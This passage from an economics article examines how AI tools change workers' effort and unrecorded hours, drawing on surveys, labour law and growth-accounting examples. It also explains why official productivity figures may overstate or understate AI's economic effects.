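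Some of that spending went into work that doesn't show up in commits. In an anonymous survey of 412 JetBrains employees, technical staff assessed the coding agents they had used. In 89% of the assessments, they had used the agent that week for something other than coding, such as analysing data or planning.

In 58% of the assessments, people said the agent had enabled them to finish tasks in the past month that they would otherwise have skipped. Of the 44 people who described this extra work, 36% had worked on unfamiliar code or in an unfamiliar field, and 25% had done tasks they would have put off or passed to someone else. Ye saw the same broadening of jobs. People who reported extra tasks also reported saving more time, a median of 12 hours in the past week compared with 4 for the others. As with the Census Bureau's question, people may not have got some of those hours back.

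Among technical users, 51% said the agents lowered their cognitive load and 31% said the agents raised it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." The change in load was almost unrelated to the hours people said they saved (a correlation of 0.11).

Some of the extra work fell on colleagues. Of the 299 people who answered a question about this, 55% had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads, 73% had received such material, compared with 50% of other staff. Technical staff typically spent an hour a week reading it and no time reworking it. As in the workslop survey, people may have misjudged which material came from AI.

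The survey was voluntary and anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the engineers who used the most tokens were also the most tired. They also couldn't infer tiredness from token counts alone, because an engineer who leaves one agent running overnight may use as many tokens as a colleague who spends a frantic day supervising five.

### Limits on monitoring and pace

Few laws limit the pace of work directly. Most restrict the data that employers collect or the decisions they base on it. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software to detect irritation in an agent's voice. But the European Commission's guidelines say that the ban doesn't cover software that infers mood from written text alone, so an employer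 can still score transcripts for mood. The ban also doesn't cover tracking customers' emotions.

The act also classes AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour. Employers that use such AI will have to inform staff and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Much of the software in the OECD survey would fall outside these rules because it contains no AI.

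EU data protection law applies whether or not an employer uses AI. Since 2018 it has required employers to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need. With some exceptions, it also gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, producing a performance score might count if managers almost always follow it.

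A newer EU directive goes further for platform workers and forbids automated systems that put "undue pressure" on them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Commission is also considering rules on algorithmic management for other workers.

In the United States, the clearest limits on the pace of work apply to warehouses. California's law, which took effect in 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million under its law over two warehouses, and Amazon disputed the findings, saying it had no fixed quotas. An order to submit 200 AI queries a month or pay a fine resembles the quotas in these laws, but the laws don't protect office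 workers.

American rules on automated decisions at work vary by state. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require many businesses to give notice if technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement in such decisions. But in October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

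Workers' representatives can negotiate limits that fit a particular workplace. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In 2024 a Hamburg court decided that this right didn't cover employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see that use. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company assistant that counts each person's queries.

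In the United States, the Teamsters union's contract through 2028 with the delivery company UPS generally prevents the company from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of satellite tracking data. This makes it harder for UPS to use this data to threaten drivers, but it doesn't limit how many parcels the company can load into a van.

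## How extra effort and hidden slack distort measures of AI's economic effects

When a delivery company loads more parcels into a van and the driver skips lunch to deliver them, output per hour rises as much as it would if better route-planning software had saved her the time. Economists judge AI's effect on the economy largely by output per hour and by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured capital and labour don't explain. Both measures overstate AI's effect when people work harder or put in unrecorded hours, and understate it when people use the time a tool saves to rest.

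### Growth accounting with hidden work

Economists calculate total factor productivity by growth accounting, which subtracts the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. A standard version, with two terms added for hidden work, is

$$Y = A\,K^{1-s}\,(H\,u\,e)^{s}$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is total factor productivity, $K$ is capital and $H$ is recorded hours. The added terms are $u$, the ratio of the hours people really work to the hours on record, and $e$, their effort per hour. The exponent $s$ is labour's share of income. If firms hire until the last hour of work adds as much as it costs, a 1% rise in labour raises output by $s$ per cent, so the income share can serve as the weight.

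Writing $g$ for the growth rate of each quantity,

$$g_Y = g_A + (1-s)\,g_K + s\,(g_H + g_u + g_e)$$

Statisticians have figures for output, capital and recorded hours, but not for $u$ or $e$. They subtract what they can measure, which leaves

$$g_Y - (1-s)\,g_K - s\,g_H = g_A + s\,(g_u + g_e)$$

Measured total factor productivity growth includes true growth, $g_A$, plus labour's share multiplied by any growth in unrecorded hours and effort.

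Suppose output rises by 5% while capital and recorded hours stay flat, but people also work 2% more hours, all unrecorded, and put 1% more effort into each hour. Labour's share of income is 0.6.

| | Growth | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0% | 0 points |
| Recorded hours | 0% | 0 points |
| **Measured total factor productivity** | | **5.0 points** |
| of which unrecorded hours | 2% | 1.2 points |
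| of which effort per hour | 1% | 0.6 points |
| of which real gain | | 3.2 points |

So extra labour accounts for 1.8 points of the apparent gain. The equation gives every hour the same weight, including late evening hours, so this figure would be lower if tired people got little done in the additional time.

Output per recorded hour also rises by 5% in this example, but output per hour actually worked rises by only 2.9%. Allowing for the extra effort as well reduces the increase to 1.9%. This is lower than the real gain of 3.2% because the staff had no extra equipment, and with the same capital, 3% more labour raises output by only 1.8%.

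The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates most American employees' working hours by subtracting paid leave from the hours employers pay for, so unpaid evening work by salaried staff can go uncounted. A steady undercount has little effect on measured productivity growth because it affects each year equally. In *Bringing Work Home*, Eldridge and Pabilonia (2010), two economists at the bureau, estimated that unpaid work at home left hours about 1% too low in the mid-2000s, and found no clear evidence that it had distorted productivity growth. AI would distort measured growth only while it was changing the amount of unrecorded work.

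Economists already try to correct productivity figures for changes in effort over the business cycle. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, reasoned that a firm short of labour will lengthen hours and push people harder at the same time, so changes in recorded hours per worker can stand in for unrecorded changes in effort. But this doesn't work if AI leads people to skip breaks while their recorded hours stay the same. The correction would be zero, and the effect of the extra effort would be counted as productivity growth.

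### When saved time becomes leisure

The same equation understates productivity growth when effort falls. Suppose AI lets everyone do their usual work with 5% less labour. With a labour share of 0.6, this is a real productivity gain of about 3%. If people stay at work for the same paid hours and rest for the time they save, effort per paid hour falls by 5%, which lowers measured productivity growth by 3 percentage points, to zero. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* infers that most of the gain in Korea did not show up in output for this reason.

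The workers still benefit. Someone who earns $40 an hour, gains two hours of rest a week and values them at her wage is $80 a week better off. She may value them less if she has to spend them looking busy at her desk. National accounts leave out her gain either way.

Extra effort and hidden slack can also cancel out. If half of a company's staff work 4% harder and the other half ease off by 4%, average effort doesn't change. The productivity figure is then roughly right, even though half the staff have a harder job than before.

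### From saved hours to national productivity

In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use workers' reports of time savings to estimate the savings across the whole economy. In November 2024, they asked people who had used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The reported savings averaged 5.4% of users' working hours, or 1.4% of the hours of all workers, including those who didn't use AI.

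An hour saved by a surgeon is worth more to the economy than an hour saved by a receptionist, so the method weights each person's hours by their wage. AI users earn more than average, so the weighting raises the saving from 1.4% to 1.9%. If people spend the saved time on more work, the economy in effect gains 1.9% more labour without any more capital. Multiplying this by a labour share of 0.57, adjusted for the industries most exposed to AI, gives a productivity gain of 1.1%.

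All of this assumes that people turn every saved hour into output. Bick and his co-authors warn that they may not. The assumption is easy to relax by adding a term, $\phi$, for the share of saved time that becomes output:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \phi \times s \times \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i h_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time that worker $i$ saves, $h_i$ is the time they work and $w_i$ is their hourly wage.

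The survey has continued every quarter. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of all working hours saved rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2024 figures were revised slightly after the first estimate. The last column below applies the original wage adjustment and labour share to the 2.2%.

| Share of saved time that becomes output | Productivity gain, November 2024 | Productivity gain, second quarter of 2026 |
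|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Half | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| All | 1.1% | 1.7% |

These are total gains since people began using the tools, and the annual gain is much smaller. Savings grew by 0.6 percentage points over six quarters, which adds at most about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026) gave a similar estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 points over the previous year, based on the growth in hours spent using AI and the efficiency gains found in workplace studies. The Economist considered this estimate almost certainly too high, because some people slack off and others produce work that somebody has to fix.

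The share $\phi$ can also be greater than one. If a tool saves an analyst two hours a week and her manager gives her three more hours of work, her output rises by more than the time saving can explain, because she also works faster or longer. A low $\phi$ is therefore a sign of slack, and a high one is a sign of intensification. To calculate it, researchers need to know the time saved and the change in output for the same people.

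Bick and his co-authors calculate that people are 33% more productive in each hour they use AI, which they note is in line with several randomised experiments. This agreement makes the reported time savings more believable, although METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about them. It doesn't help estimate $\phi$, because an experiment that times a writing task ends before the writer uses the time saved.

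A comparison of industries comes closer to testing whether saved time becomes output. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries with one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. But saving 1% of hours can raise output per hour by only about 1%, even if all the saved time goes into work, so something else must account for most of the difference. It could be harder work, strong demand for what those industries sell, or layoffs of their less productive staff. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries, and the St. Louis Fed's economists don't claim that AI caused the faster growth.

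### Checking, quality and health

Surveys of time savings rely on answers from the person who used the tool, but much of the extra work can fall on someone else. Savings of 2.2% come to about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. If the average worker also spends an extra 15 minutes a week reading or correcting colleagues' AI output, the net saving is 38 minutes, and the largest estimate in the table falls from 1.7% to 1.2%. The estimate falls further if senior people do the checking, as they often did at JetBrains, because the method gives more weight to the time of higher-paid workers.

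Official measures of output per hour include the paid time people spend checking work, but not the unpaid time they spend checking it in the evening. When reviewers skip checks, as many did at the software company that doubled its output, the measures don't reflect the errors they miss until those errors start to cost money.

Lower quality is harder to account for. Suppose a consultancy uses AI to write 10% more reports with the same staff, but the reports are worse. If clients don't notice, sales and measured output both rise by 10%. If clients notice and pay 10% less per report, sales hardly change, but statisticians who can't measure the drop in quality will treat the lower price as an ordinary price cut. After adjusting for it, they still find 10% more output.

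Improvements in quality go uncounted for the same reason. The Noösphere's *Time Doesn't Trickle Down Either* draws a parallel with housework. It cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), which argued that appliances such as washing machines made each chore easier but raised the standards women had to meet, so the average housewife saved little labour. An office where every memo now needs a chart may be similar. The memos are better and people are no less busy, but if the firm charges clients the same, its measured output doesn't change.

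Damage to health often appears later and in someone else's accounts. In Green's terms, a person who works harder than they can sustain is using up their health to produce more. Suppose a team of ten works 5% harder for a year, then one member burns out and takes three months of paid sick leave. The team loses 2.5% of its working time in the second year, half of what it gained in the first. But output per hour barely changes, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes paid leave from the hours it counts. The worker's medical care also adds to national output.

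### Why job counts and exposure scores miss intensification

Three hypothetical firms each employ ten people in the same occupation. Each firm produces 10% more than last year with the same staff and recorded hours. At the first, AI does the extra work. At the second, employees finish it at home, and at the third, they work through their breaks. Employment records and output per recorded hour are identical for all three firms.

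The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* drew on a quarterly survey of businesses around the lower Midwest and upper South. It found that AI was helping firms expand output with their existing staff, and that most firms expected little or no AI-related change in staffing over the next year. That is good news about jobs, but it doesn't show whether existing staff have more to do. A fall in employment wouldn't settle this either, because payroll records don't show whether a firm cut more jobs than its AI tools could cover.

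AI exposure scores are also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the correlation between an occupation group's predicted exposure and its actual use of AI was fairly high in 2024, at 0.67, but that means predicted exposure accounts for less than half of the variation in use. The new indexes of actual use in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) show that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. An exposure score is the same for users and non-users in an occupation, so averaging can hide a large effect on a few heavy users.

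Even with better data on AI use, researchers would have to measure whether work has become more intense, because exposure and use are only possible causes of intensification. To learn about effort, they have to compare exposure or use with some measure of pace, breaks or tiredness, rather than with employment.

### The American figures in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output grew by 4.9% while recorded hours didn't change, which is very close to the example above.

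Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the change over a year is a better guide. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, revised up from the first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. The St. Louis Fed's 2026 speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* is optimistic about AI but concludes that it isn't yet clear whether productivity growth has risen to a sustainably higher rate.

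Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a fast-growing economy. Higher productivity can account for weak hiring, but that doesn't show what made each hour more productive. The Economist lists several possible causes besides AI tools. Spending on data centres has pushed up output, while tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. The gap between output and employment growth has also reached at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

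None of these figures includes a measure of effort. At the current labour share, a 1% rise in effort per hour would add about half a percentage point to output per hour, or roughly a fifth of the past year's growth. A 1% fall would hide a real gain of the same size. Both changes are too small to notice in the published series.

Workers' share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the bureau's series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% because it divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. The bureau's measure also includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour.

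A falling labour share could mean that employers are getting more work out of people without paying for it, that machines are doing more of the work, or that a few very profitable companies have grown faster than the rest. Any of these could also help explain why profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 18.7% higher than a year earlier.

If labor's share of income fell because profits rose, 52.7% is too low a weight for labor in growth accounting, because an extra hour of work adds as much output as before even if the worker gets less of it. A 1% rise in effort would then raise output by more than half a percent, and more of the recent productivity growth could come from people working harder.

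Hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the year, after inflation. This is a raise only if people are working no longer and no harder than before. If a salaried employee's pay rises by 0.7% in real terms, but she works 1% more hours without extra pay and puts 1% more effort into each, her pay per unit of effort falls by 1.3%. Official earnings statistics would still show her as better off.

### What executives report

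Company executives have reported much smaller gains from AI than their employees' time savings would imply. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the four countries, and the executives' earlier forecasts of their firms' sales and staffing had been fairly accurate. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI. Yet 89% of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

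The average reported effect on productivity was 0.29%. If every hour American workers reported saving became output, productivity would rise by between 1.1% and 1.7%. Taken literally, the two surveys suggest that between a sixth and a quarter of the saved time became output.

We would expect this if employees were hiding their time savings, but there are more ordinary explanations. The executives chose from five answers: no effect, a rise of less than 5%, a rise of more than 5%, or a fall of either size. Yotzov and colleagues counted the smaller changes as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%. An executive might well describe a gain of half a per cent as no effect. If every firm that reported no effect had gained that much, the average would be about 0.7%. Employees may also have overestimated the time they saved.

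Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a similar puzzle in a survey of 734 executives, and think the likely reason is a delay in revenue. A firm may spend a year reorganising its work around AI before it has anything more to sell. If staff do this in paid time, productivity dips first and recovers later. But if they learn the tools at home in the evenings, there is no dip, and the later gain seems to have taken no extra time.

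The executives' answers contain even less information about effort than the official figures do. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as the volume of sales per employee, with no adjustment for hours worked. If everyone at a firm worked an extra two hours a week and sold 5% more as a result, an accurate executive would report a 5% rise in productivity. Whether the executive credited the rise to AI would depend on what they believed about the tool.

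Executives' forecasts are a better guide to what may happen to workloads. American executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% and cut employment by 1.2% over the next three years. If a firm plans its staffing and targets on that basis, but AI adds only the 0.3% that firms reported for the past three years, the firm will miss its targets unless the remaining staff make up the other 2% by working longer or harder. In Britain, executives expect about two thirds of the job losses to come from hiring fewer people, so much of the pressure on staff could build up without layoffs. Employees don't seem to expect this pressure. When Yotzov and colleagues asked American workers the same questions, the workers predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

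### Better measures

The cheapest improvement would be to ask the same people about effort several times. Statistical agencies already run large employment surveys, and could add a question about AI use and the British questions about high speed and tight deadlines. With 10,000 people, half of whom start using AI between two rounds, researchers could compare the share working at very high speed in that half with the share in the rest, and estimate the difference to within two or three percentage points. The agencies could also add the Korean survey's separate questions about total hours, active hours and output.

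People's idea of normal effort can change as everyone around them speeds up. Concrete questions, such as how many breaks someone took yesterday or how many tasks they had open at once, are less affected by this change than asking whether they work hard.

Time diaries need to record AI use. The American Time Use Survey could ask whether people used an AI tool during each period of work, which would replace guesses based on occupation. It would also need to record work that overlaps with another activity. The survey mostly records one main activity at a time, so if someone sends prompts over lunch, the diary lists lunch and misses the work. A follow-up question about work during meals, travel and television would capture some of the activity that Ye observed in the office and heard was happening at home.

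Governments could also measure the gap between paid and worked hours. Britain's Labour Force Survey already has separate questions on paid and unpaid overtime. Linking such answers to payroll records would be especially useful in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on recorded hours but had no measure of unpaid ones. In the growth-accounting example, knowing the true hours would reduce measured productivity growth from 5% to 3.8%, leaving only the 0.6 percentage points from extra effort hidden.

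Researchers still need trials to find out whether AI caused a change in workload. These trials should run for at least a year and follow whole teams and the people who receive their work. Besides output, they should track paid and unpaid hours, effort, errors that surface later, sick leave, resignations and pay. Employers already hold much of this in payroll and personnel records, and a few short questions each month about unpaid work, breaks and tiredness would supply most of the rest.
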